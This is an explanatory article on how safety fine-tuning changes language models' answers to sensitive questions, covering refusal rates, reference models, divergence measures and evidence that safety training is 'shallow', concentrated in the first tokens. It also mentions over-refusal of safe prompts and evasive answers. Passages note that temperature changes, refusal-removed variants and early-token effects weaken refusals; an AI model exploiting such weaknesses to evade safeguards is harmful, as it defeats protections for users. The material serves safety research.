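# How safety fine-tuning changes a language model's answers on sensitive topics, and what it costs

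## What safety fine-tuning does to a model

A language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests or respond to them carefully. Developers use it because models learn from text that includes a lot of material on drugs, self-harm, hacking and hate speech, and can reproduce that material for anyone who asks. Some requests about these sensitive topics are harmful, but many are legitimate. A nurse, a worried parent and a person planning an overdose may type the same question about a painkiller. If the model receives only the question, training that changes the answer for one of them changes it for all three. Safety fine-tuning can also change the phrasing and variety of answers that contain no refusal.

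### How a model assigns probability to an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token using those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a fresh set for the next position. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives a plain-language account of this loop for engineers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

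P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The output distribution is the full set of these probabilities for a given prompt, over either next tokens or whole answers. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. The model might give "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 (these numbers are invented). If "maximum" then follows "The" half the time, answers that open with "The maximum" have a combined probability of 0.3.

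The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position add up to 1. If training raises the probability of opening with "Sorry" from 0.02 to 0.40, the other openings lose a total of 0.38, and answers that begin with them become less likely. A change aimed at refusals therefore necessarily affects other answers too. The variety users see also depends on the sampling program's temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before each token is drawn, so two people can sample the same model and see different amounts of variety.

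### What pretraining leaves a model able to say

In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a very large collection of text and adjusts its weights, the learned numbers inside the network, so that its predictions improve. This produces the pretrained model, or base model. Its output distribution is in effect a guess about how a document that began with the prompt would continue. The paracetamol question might come from a health service's web page, where an answer would follow, or from an exam paper, where the next line would most likely be another question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that, as a result, base models tend to repeat the question, make up extra ones, add background to it, or answer in a form that people don't much like.

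Base models also refuse some requests, even without safety fine-tuning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested the base version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process. The model refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones. A likely source of these refusals is the training text. The researchers gathered 1,800 documents from Olmo's pretraining and mid-training data containing paragraphs that open with stock phrases like "As an AI".

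Some developers deliberately add safety measures during pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a standard base model complied with 44% of unsafe prompts, compared with 11% for one whose pretraining included such measures. Because a base model may already have been trained to be cautious, comparing it with its tuned version can miss caution that both share.

### The stages after pretraining, and where safety enters

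The training that follows pretraining takes much less computation. Türkoğlu reports that pretraining GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training it to follow instructions, which produced InstructGPT, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning.

Developers now more often mix safety examples into general-purpose training stages than give safety a stage of its own. These stages are usually supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data went into a model. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) instead divides training into pretraining, instruction tuning and a separate safety fine-tuning stage.

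Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of those answers. It minimises −log P(good answer | prompt), averaged over the examples. Instruction tuning applies this method to everyday requests. For safety, developers add harmful requests paired with a refusal or a careful reply, often alongside harmless requests paired with a full answer.

Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then trains to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. In the form that Jain and colleagues give, it maximises

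log σ(β·a − γ·b)

where a is the rise in the log-probability of the better answer since the start of this stage, b is the same quantity for the worse answer, β and γ are positive weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a sensitive prompt the better answer might be a polite refusal and the worse one a set of instructions.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that receive a high reward. The reward can come from a reward model, a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem against the correct one, or another language model. For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A detailed answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.2 would earn 0.18, while a general answer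 with helpfulness 0.6 and safety 1.0 would earn 0.6, so training favours the general answer. An older style of reward, based only on whether the model had correctly refused, would not distinguish a useful general answer from an empty one.

Olmo 3 is one of the few models whose safety examples anyone can count, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published its data for every training stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The counts below are for the 7B "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The last column gives its score on the team's own safety tests after each stage (higher is safer).

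| Stage | Prompts | Safety prompts | Share | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,268,468 | 89,642 | 4.0% | 65.8 |
| DPO | 200,000 | 11,881 | 5.9% | 67.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 | no safety category | – | 70.7 |

The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning came in the stage with no safety category. In the "Instruct" version, which answers directly, the score fell from 89.9 to 87.6 in the corresponding stage, which also had no safety category. These changes are modest, but they mean behaviour on sensitive topics can shift while the developer trains the model for mathematics, code and general chat.

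In the DPO pairs for the Think data, the preferred answer to every prompt came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model. Nobody ranked the pairs for safety. DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers to safety prompts in the supervised stage. Much of the way Olmo answers sensitive questions, including its phrasing, therefore probably comes from other companies' models.

### What changes in the answers

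Put the paracetamol question to a base model and it may give the correct daily maximum, list three more questions about painkillers, or wander off into a forum thread. A tuned model nearly always treats the question as a question. Beyond that, safety training can change the answer in several ways, and they often occur together:

- refusal, where the model declines to give a dose;
- hedging, where it gives the dose but surrounds it with warnings about liver damage and advice to see a doctor;
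- deflection, where it recommends reading the packet or calling a pharmacist and never gets to the number;
- a narrower range of answers, so that a hundred people who ask get nearly the same paragraph;
- different wording, where the number is the same but the opening, the layout and the tone are not.

Developers now train for some of the middle ground. Yuan and colleagues teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a refusal that points the user to something else, and a safe completion, which gives as much help as safety allows. Their example is a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier o3, which was trained mainly to comply or refuse, answered in full when the wording was neutral and refused outright when it sounded more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same facts. GPT-5 withheld the figures when answering the neutral version and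 pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets instead. A professional who sets up displays might consider that answer helpful or evasive.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark that varies the apparent intent of a request while keeping the task the same, found that some models switched between these modes after minor rephrasing. A model's answer to one phrasing of the paracetamol question is therefore a poor guide to how it handles the topic.

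Fine-tuning makes many changes of wording that are easy to overlook. Lin and colleagues had the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 answer 1,000 instructions, and checked how the base version ranked the chosen token at each position. The token was the base model's top choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The rest were mostly stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot". The comparison covers all the tuning Llama 2 received, so it can't show how much of the shift was due to safety. It also looks only at rankings, so it misses changes in probability, such as a rise from 0.4 to 0.99 for a token that was already the top choice.

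*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) looked for tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the tuned model did, including on harmful prompts. Most were punctuation, formatting and structural words. The paper concludes that safety training shifts probabilities across the whole vocabulary, not only for harmful words. The evidence does not fully support this, because the base model was Llama 3.1 and the tuned model was Llama 3, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two releases.

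### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities from information theory put numbers on these changes. Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(i) log₂ P(i)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes i, and base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. Suppose the paracetamol question has only two outcomes, an answer and a refusal. A base model that answers with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If tuning moves both probabilities to 0.5, the entropy rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Safety training has then made the model less predictable, as happens when it leaves a model about equally likely to answer or refuse.

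More often, tuning lowers entropy. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) converts entropy per token into a "branching factor", roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model chooses among. Tuning as a whole, which includes safety tuning, cut that number by a factor of two to five over full answers and by as much as a factor of ten, from 12 to 1.2, at the start of an answer. Refusals are an extreme case. Jain and colleagues found refusals in real models so uniform that they used a single token to represent all of them in their simplified laboratory version.

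Entropy has a blind spot, however. A model that answers with probability 0.1 and refuses with probability 0.9 also has an entropy of 0.47 bits, the same as the base model above, though its behaviour has reversed. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence catches this, because it compares two distributions outcome by outcome:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log₂ [P(i) / Q(i)]

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. For the reversed model against the base model it comes to 2.54 bits. For the fence-sitting model, with P as the tuned distribution (0.5, 0.5) and Q as the base (0.9, 0.1), the sum is

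0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.53 bits. A KL figure is hard to interpret without its order, because KL divergence weights each answer by its probability under the distribution named first. D(tuned‖base) is large when the tuned model often produces something the base model rarely did, such as a new refusal. D(base‖tuned) is large when the tuned model has almost stopped producing something the base model often did. If the chance of an answer falls from 0.9 to 0.001, D(tuned‖base) is 3.3 bits and D(base‖tuned) is 8.5 bits.

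### Weights, system prompts and filters

A chatbot's refusal can come from the model's weights, the system prompt or a filter. Fine-tuning changes only the weights. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the operator usually puts ahead of the user's message. There may also be filters, which are separate programs that check the request or the draft answer and block it, sometimes wrongly.

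Prompts can substantially change a model's behavior without changing its weights. Lin and colleagues gave untuned models a system prompt and three worked examples in a helpful, careful style. Strong base models then matched or beat some tuned models on their tests. Wang and colleagues found that even supplying the first few words of a reply could considerably shift a base model's refusal rate.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to behave as if certain instructions were in its prompt. To prepare their supervised examples, Yuan and colleagues put the text of the safety policy into the prompt, collect the model's answer, and then delete the policy text from the training example. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to give policy-guided answers without the policy in the prompt.

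A researcher can fairly easily separate an open model's own behavior from the effects of a system prompt or filter by running the weights without either. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's website usually can't do this, so a refusal there is evidence about the whole product, including any system prompt and filters.

Once the effect of the weights is isolated, evaluating a claim about side effects means asking how far the output distribution moved and from what starting point, what caused the change, and who gains or loses from it. The cause can be hard to identify because the safety examples, the rest of the tuning data and the tendencies of the model that wrote the answers can all have similar effects. As for who gains or loses, a uniform, cautious reply about paracetamol may suit the worried parent but be useless to a researcher who needs the model to reproduce what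 a thousand different people would say.

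## Choosing what to compare the tuned model with

Suppose a tuned model gives a dose in 60% of its answers to the paracetamol question. That figure alone doesn't show whether safety fine-tuning made the model more cautious. Suppose also that the pretrained model gave a dose 30% of the time and rambled otherwise, while a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from just before safety training gave one 95% of the time. Then tuning as a whole made the model more likely to give a dose, but safety training made it much less likely to. The distribution that a researcher compares the tuned model with is called the reference distribution, and a claim about side effects means little unless the reader knows which one the researcher used.

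### What each reference isolates

The pretrained model is usually the easiest reference to get, because many developers of open models publish it alongside the tuned one. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, collected 120 such pairs. They tested how well each model predicted 10,050 choices that people had made in repeated games, such as bargaining over a sum of money. The pretrained model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. This is good evidence that tuning as a whole can make a model worse at predicting human behaviour. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety examples, and neither can Lin and colleagues' comparison of the two Llama 2 versions.

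The instruction-tuned checkpoint from just before safety training is a closer reference. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report on both versions of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. On 218 harmful requests that were not in the training data, the checkpoint refused roughly 1–3% and the finished model 97.2%. Both versions had instruction tuning, so it can't explain the jump. But the safety stage combined 1,539 examples of refusals with 280 of helpful answers and 1,700 of general-purpose material, so the comparison shows the effect of the whole stage rather than of the refusals alone.

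Developers who mix safety examples into general training have no checkpoint that lacks only the safety training. They can instead train the model twice, with and without the safety data. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open model built on Llama 3.1, includes this experiment for supervised fine-tuning of the 8B version. Leaving out the safety data lowered the safety score from 93.1 to 74.7, while every other score stayed within two points. Because the score was still 74.7 without that data, either the ordinary instruction data or the pretrained model must already have supplied a good deal of safe behaviour.

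The Manacá checkpoint had almost none. The two projects used different tests, so the contrast is rough, but it suggests that instruction tuning can leave a model either very compliant or fairly cautious before safety training proper begins. Comparing the pretrained model with the released one could therefore understate or overstate the effect of safety training.

Many open models also have variants with the refusal behaviour removed. Comparing one with the released model holds the instruction tuning roughly constant. However, *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of removing refusal behaviour on simulated survey answers differed in size and direction between models.

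An external target distribution comes from outside any model, such as from the answers that a thousand people gave to a survey, or the real abusive messages that a moderation filter has to recognise. Benchmarks such as SimBench score models against human answers. A target is the right reference when someone needs the model for a particular job, and people's approval of the model's answers is a poor substitute for that target. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, distinguish the answers people prefer from an AI from the answers they would give themselves. They found that training on preferences made human answers less probable under the model, even when the preferences also came from people.

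The choice of target can also reverse a result. In Shapira and colleagues' study, tuned models were better at predicting one-off games (in 57 of 71 pairs) and choices between lotteries (in 62 of 90). Someone who tested only lotteries would have concluded that tuning makes models more like people.

### Pretrained models also refuse

The pretrained model is an imperfect reference because it already refuses some harmful requests. In a 2024 forum study, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat versions refused 90%. On this evidence, tuning added 42 percentage points of refusal. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a different set of harmful requests and measured refusal rates of 48.0% for Llama 3 8B, 35.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 15.6% for Mistral 7B. Olmo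 3's 56.3% is high, but not unusually so compared with these rates.

Base models may refuse some requests because ChatGPT's refusals leaked onto the web and into their training data. This could apply to Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, which were trained after ChatGPT came out. But LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT, and that model still refused about half the time. Its refusals were short and blunt, often just statements that it didn't understand or couldn't help, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. People write "sorry, I can't help with that" online for many reasons, and a base model can learn the phrase from them.

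Readers of the forum study pointed to filtered and synthetic pretraining data as another possible source of the refusals. Google filtered Gemma 2's data to reduce unsafe text. If that removes many examples of people complying with harmful requests, refusals become relatively more likely. The developers of Qwen2 used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining text and also added instruction data. It isn't clear whether they did the same for Qwen 1.5, the version in the study. Filtering and synthetic data may well raise refusal rates, but LLaMA 1's refusals suggest that a model can learn to refuse without them.

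When developers add safety measures before fine-tuning, the baseline model already shows some of their effect. *Safety Pretraining* turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added safety reflections to pretraining, which cut the success rate of attacks on the base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a second version, before any fine-tuning. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) moved safety training to a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In one of its tests on Qwen3-4B, after fine-tuning on data the models had generated themselves, attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time with that stage and 11.4% without it.

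It therefore helps to choose a base model with published training data, such as Olmo 3, and to report its refusal rate next to the tuned model's. It also helps to read a sample of the base model's answers, because a model that doesn't refuse may not be complying either. Wang and colleagues ran a classifier over the Olmo answers to unsafe prompts, excluding refusals, and it labelled only 62% of them harmful.

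### Prompt format and sampling settings

Tuned models are trained to respond to prompts in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A pretrained model's training data may include little or no text in that layout. If a researcher prompts each model in its usual format, the models differ in both their weights and their prompts.

An unfamiliar template can make a model's answers much worse. Menezes and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned Manacá checkpoint the same questions in the template it was trained on and in three it had never seen. The average probability of the tokens it generated fell from 0.656 with the familiar template to 0.347 with the unfamiliar ones. In one unfamiliar template, it answered a question about photosynthesis by describing a photograph. They used only four questions, so the size of the drop is a rough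 estimate.

Much smaller changes can affect how often a model refuses. Wang and colleagues started each of the Olmo base model's replies with "Okay," and varied only what came before that word. The model refused 38.3% of unsafe prompts when the word followed a space and 81.9% when it followed a full stop and a blank line. The effect did not carry over to the two Qwen base models they tried, but it shows that a single refusal rate can be a poor measure of how readily a base model refuses.

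The template also makes tuned models' answers less varied. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five tuned models the same tasks, once with the full chat template and once as a bare instruction. The bare instruction produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models were asked for a metaphor about time. With templates, they mostly wrote about rivers and weavers. Without templates, their answers also included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

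This narrowing is more than an artefact, because the template has its effect largely through what the model learned in fine-tuning, and chatbot users nearly always get the template. A researcher interested in users' experience should therefore keep the template, but one who wants to know what changed in the weights should run both models in both formats. Shapira and colleagues did this. Pretrained models won by 9.7 to 1 with each model in its own format, 5.0 to 1 when both had plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both had the chat template, so the difference in format may have inflated the gap but clearly didn't create it.

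Format causes a further problem when the model must choose from a fixed set of options. Researchers usually read the probabilities of the option tokens and rescale them to add up to 1. If the model gives those tokens only 5% of its probability, the rescaled figures describe a small and possibly unrepresentative part of its behaviour. Shapira and colleagues dropped any pair of models in which either gave the options less than 80% of its probability on average. When they replaced their structured prompt with a looser one, the options' share fell from about 90% to below 10% in base models.

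On sensitive topics, some of the probability that a model doesn't assign to the listed answers may go to refusals. If the probabilities of the listed answers are rescaled to sum to 1, a model that refuses 60% of the time and otherwise answers exactly as people do would appear to match them perfectly. Counting refusal as an extra option avoids this.

Sampling settings are easier to control, and both models in a comparison need the same ones. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier findings that changing the temperature alone can make a tuned model refuse harmful requests substantially less often. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found no discernible effect of temperature on harmfulness in models based on Mistral, so the effect seems to depend on the model. When the researcher has access to the probabilities, reading them directly is better still,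 because some sampling methods cut off the least likely tokens and so hide the rare answers that tuning may have made rarer.

Training itself adds some randomness. When the Tülu 3 team repeated supervised fine-tuning of the 70B model with three random seeds, the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, while the 8B model's score barely changed. So for a large model, a difference of a point or two between one run with safety data and one without it could easily be chance.

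### Measuring the distance between answers

With a reference chosen, the researcher needs a measure of how far the tuned model is from it. Take a survey question with four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and these invented distributions:

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
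| Pretrained model | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.34 |
| Tuned model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

A nat is the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The tuned model's answers have a third of the entropy of the human answers, so they vary much too little.

**Total variation** is the simplest distance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

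The total variation between people and the pretrained model is ½ × (0.05 + 0 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.05. Between people and the tuned model it is ½ × (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.17 + 0.08) = 0.50, so half of the tuned model's probability would have to move to other answers to match people's distribution. Total variation runs from 0 to 1, doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions, and is easy to explain.

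The tuned model is also 0.55 from the pretrained one. That number measures only how far tuning moved the answers. Here the movement was harmful, because people are spread over all four answers. If the question had been factual and the first answer correct, the same movement would have been an improvement.

The two orders of **KL divergence** give quite different results here. With the human answers first, the four terms are

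D(people‖tuned) = 0.40 ln(0.40/0.90) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.03) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.02)
≈ −0.324 + 0.538 + 0.379 + 0.161 ≈ 0.75 nats

With the tuned model first, they are

D(tuned‖people) ≈ 0.730 − 0.090 − 0.057 − 0.032 ≈ 0.55 nats

Nearly all of D(people‖tuned) comes from the three answers that the tuned model rarely gives. People choose them 60% of the time, so they have a lot of weight. In D(tuned‖people), those answers have a combined weight of only 0.10, and the divergence comes from the tuned model choosing "strongly agree" more often than people do. Suppose further tuning cut the probability of "strongly disagree" from 0.02 to 0.001 and gave the difference to "strongly agree". D(people‖tuned) would rise from 0.75 to 1.04, but D(tuned‖people) only from 0.55 to 0.61. If the probability of "strongly disagree" fell to zero, D(people‖tuned) would be infinite.

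For simulating a survey, D(people‖tuned) is usually more useful, because the main worry is losing answers that real people give. D(tuned‖reference) is better for spotting new refusals. Reporting both takes very little extra work.

**Jensen–Shannon divergence** avoids the infinities. It takes the midpoint M of the two distributions and averages the KL divergence of each from it:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

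The result is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This makes it a sensible choice for survey data, where a rare answer may have no respondents in a small group. In the example, it is 0.003 for the pretrained model and 0.15 for the tuned one.

None of these measures accounts for the order of the answers. The pretrained model in the example has moved 0.05 of its probability from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". If it had moved the same amount to "agree", the total variation would still be 0.05, although the error would be much milder. The **Wasserstein distance** accounts for order by multiplying each piece of probability by the number of steps it moves, then adding the results. It uses the smallest total that can turn one distribution into the other. The move to "strongly disagree" adds 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, while the move to "agree" would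 add 0.05. The tuned model's distance from people is 0.83. This measure suits scales of agreement or satisfaction, but it makes no sense for a question such as which party someone voted for, where the options have no natural order.

The two kinds of measure can rank the same results differently. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, asked Qwen3-32B to answer questions from several large surveys without further training. By Wasserstein distance, its answers were much further from those of real respondents on one round of the European Social Survey (1.41) than on the China Family Panel Studies (0.78), but by Jensen–Shannon divergence they were slightly closer (0.25 against 0.29). Wasserstein distances also grow with the number of steps on the answer scale, so comparing them between questions with different scales is risky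 unless the researcher first divides by the scale's length.

Any of these distances needs to be compared with the distance that random sampling alone would produce. Huang and colleagues estimated this by treating a small random sample of real respondents as if it were a model's prediction. The sample's average Wasserstein distance from the full survey was 0.135, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 for the three models they prompted without training. The same check is useful in the four-answer example, where a random sample of 100 people would differ from the whole population by a total variation of about 0.07 on average. If the human figures came from a survey that small, the pretrained model's 0.05 would be indistinguishable from a perfect match, but the tuned model's 0.50 would still be far larger than chance could produce.

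### Free text

When the model writes free text, nobody can list all the possible answers. A researcher who can read both models' probabilities can instead give them the same text and compare their next-token distributions at each position. Wang and colleagues did this with KL divergence in both directions to compare a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The two models need the same token vocabulary. If the text is sampled from the tuned model, it will include little that only the base model would have written, so a researcher worried about lost answers should also compare the models on text from the base model or from people.

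Without access to probabilities, the researcher has to draw many answers from each model and compare the samples. Sorting the answers into a few categories, such as "gives the dose", "gives the dose with warnings" and "refuses", allows the researcher to compare how often each category occurs, using total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence. The comparison is reliable only if the categories are well chosen and the person or program sorting the answers is accurate.

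Yun and colleagues measured variety in two ways. For some tasks, they had GPT-4o label each of 1,024 answers and computed the entropy of the labels. Their printed formula can't exceed 1, but some of their scores are above 4, so the entropy scores are safe to compare only with one another. For other tasks, they converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the distance between pairs of answers to the same prompt. On one story-completion task, Llama 3 8B scored 0.19 with the chat template and 0.38 without it.

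Both methods measure the spread within one set of answers, so, like entropy, they can't distinguish a model that always refuses the paracetamol question from one that always gives the same dose. To distinguish these models, the researcher also has to measure the distance between the two models' answers.

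## Measuring where in an answer the change lies

Two tuned models can have the same average divergence from their base model even if tuning changed only the opening words of one model's answers but slightly rephrased every sentence of the other's. Comparing next-token distributions one position at a time distinguishes these cases.

### Divergence by token position

The procedure needs access to both models' probabilities and a set of prompts with fixed answers. The researcher then follows these steps:

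1. Feed both models the same prompt and the same beginning of the answer, up to but not including token k.
2. Record each model's distribution for token k and compute the KL divergence between the two.
3. Add the answer's own token k to the text, even if neither model favoured it, and move to the next position.
4. At each position, average the divergences over all the answers long enough to reach it.

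In the form that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use, the result is

KL(k) = (1/|S_k|) Σ D(P_tuned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ P_base(· | x, y_<k))

where x is the prompt, y_<k is the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and S_k is the set of prompt–answer pairs whose answer has at least k tokens. The sum runs over that set.

A curve that starts high and falls means that tuning changed how answers begin much more than how the model continues from a given beginning. Suppose a base model opens its answer to the paracetamol question with "The" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, tuning reverses those figures, and both models continue identically from the same first word. The divergence is 1.76 nats at the first token and zero at every later one. Yet if answers that open with "The" always give the dose and those that open with "Sorry" never do, the share of people who get it falls from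 90% to 10%. Users can therefore see a large change in the later text even when the curve is near zero at late positions.

The source of the fixed answers also matters. If the tuned model generated them and each position's divergence is weighted by the share of answers that reach it, the divergences add up to the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. This doesn't hold for answers from other sources.

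The averaging in the last step can also produce a falling curve when the divergence doesn't fall in any answer. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are 30 tokens long and have a divergence of 2 at every token, while the other 40 are 200 tokens long and have a divergence of 0.5 at every token. The average is 1.4 up to token 30 and 0.5 after that, because only the long answers remain. Repeating the calculation on the long answers alone would reveal the problem by giving a flat curve at 0.5.

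*A2D* (2025) adapts the procedure to diffusion language models, which can fill in an answer's tokens in orders other than left to right. It measures divergence by filling step instead of by position. The divergence still decayed in every filling order tested.

### Shallow safety training

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made the best-known use of this method in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions. The fixed answers were harmful and came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

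The chat models almost never begin such answers themselves. Llama's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The later part of the curve therefore shows how the chat models would continue from an opening they rarely produce.

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues supplied the first words of a refusal and let the base model write the rest. The table gives the share of answers GPT-4 rated harmful.

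| Model and opening | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no opening supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Base, "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Base, "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Chat, no opening supplied | 0% | 2.1% |

With the longer phrase, the base models were about as safe as the chat versions. They had evidently learned in pretraining how a refusal usually continues, so tuning could make them much safer just by making them start one. After only "I apologize", though, they still gave a harmful answer about one time in seven. The test also set a low bar for safety, because GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as harmful. A rambling or mildly harmful answer therefore passed.

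Qi and colleagues point out that Lin and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in answers to ordinary instructions, where the gap between base and tuned models also shrank as the answer went on. A shrinking gap on harmful prompts alone is therefore weak evidence that the safety examples caused it. Running the same procedure on everyday prompts shows how much of the early peak is common to all tuning.

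The choice of reference model can also change the shape of the curve. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request and write a decision token before it responds. Its divergence from an unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision token and then faded, but its divergence from the base model was high from the first token onward. The unaligned counterpart was also far from the base model throughout, so the new answer format probably accounts for much of the trained model's divergence from the base model.

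### Why later tokens change less

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how few training examples begin with harmful content. In supervised fine-tuning, people rarely write answers that start with harmful instructions and then turn into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all of the model's answers open with a refusal, training has few harmful beginnings left to correct.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* instead attributes this to a weaker gradient at later positions. The gradient determines how far and in what direction each error moves the model's weights. According to the paper, early tokens get a strong gradient because they have a short chain of dependencies and influence every later prediction, whereas a late token affects little beyond its own prediction. On this account, safety training is incomplete at later positions, where the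 base model's habits remain. This can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining uses the same kind of loss and models still learn a great deal from tokens deep inside a document.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue more specifically that the signal is weak because the base model can already predict most of a refusal once it has begun. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 0.02 therefore gets about 20 times the push of one at 0.95. They tested this on the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off.

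Their proof that later gradients are small assumes probabilities close to 1. In ordinary prose, as they acknowledge, a probability around 0.5 is already high, because there are many ways to say the same thing. At 0.5 the gradient is still about half its maximum, so later gradients are smaller but still substantial.

Young (2026) argues in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that shallow training is the best solution to the usual objective, which penalises both harm and distance from the base model. Changing a token's probability reduces expected harm only if the choice of that token affects how harmful the answer turns out to be. Suppose the first token is either "Sorry" or "Step", each with a probability of 0.5, and "Sorry" always leads to a harm score of 0 and "Step" to a score of 1. The variance of the harm score is 0.25, and the first token accounts for all of it. Later tokens then get no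 gradient from the harm term, so the distance penalty keeps their probabilities the same as in the base model. If the two openings instead led to expected harm of 0.2 and 0.8, the first token would account for 0.09 of the variance and later tokens for the remaining 0.16.

Young calls each position's share of this variance its harm information. When the weight on harm is small, the divergence at a position is at most a constant times its harm information. The derivation assumes that each position has its own parameters, but a real network uses the same parameters at every position, so a change at one position can also affect others.

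Young's account implies the peak should occur where the harm is decided, which need not be at the start. In an answer about paracetamol, the harm might be decided at the number of tablets. The curve in *ShallowDefend* fits this prediction because it peaks near the decision token. Distance from the start alone would not easily explain that result.

Preference data may add to the effect. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that what distinguishes a preferred answer from a rejected one is often concentrated in the early tokens.

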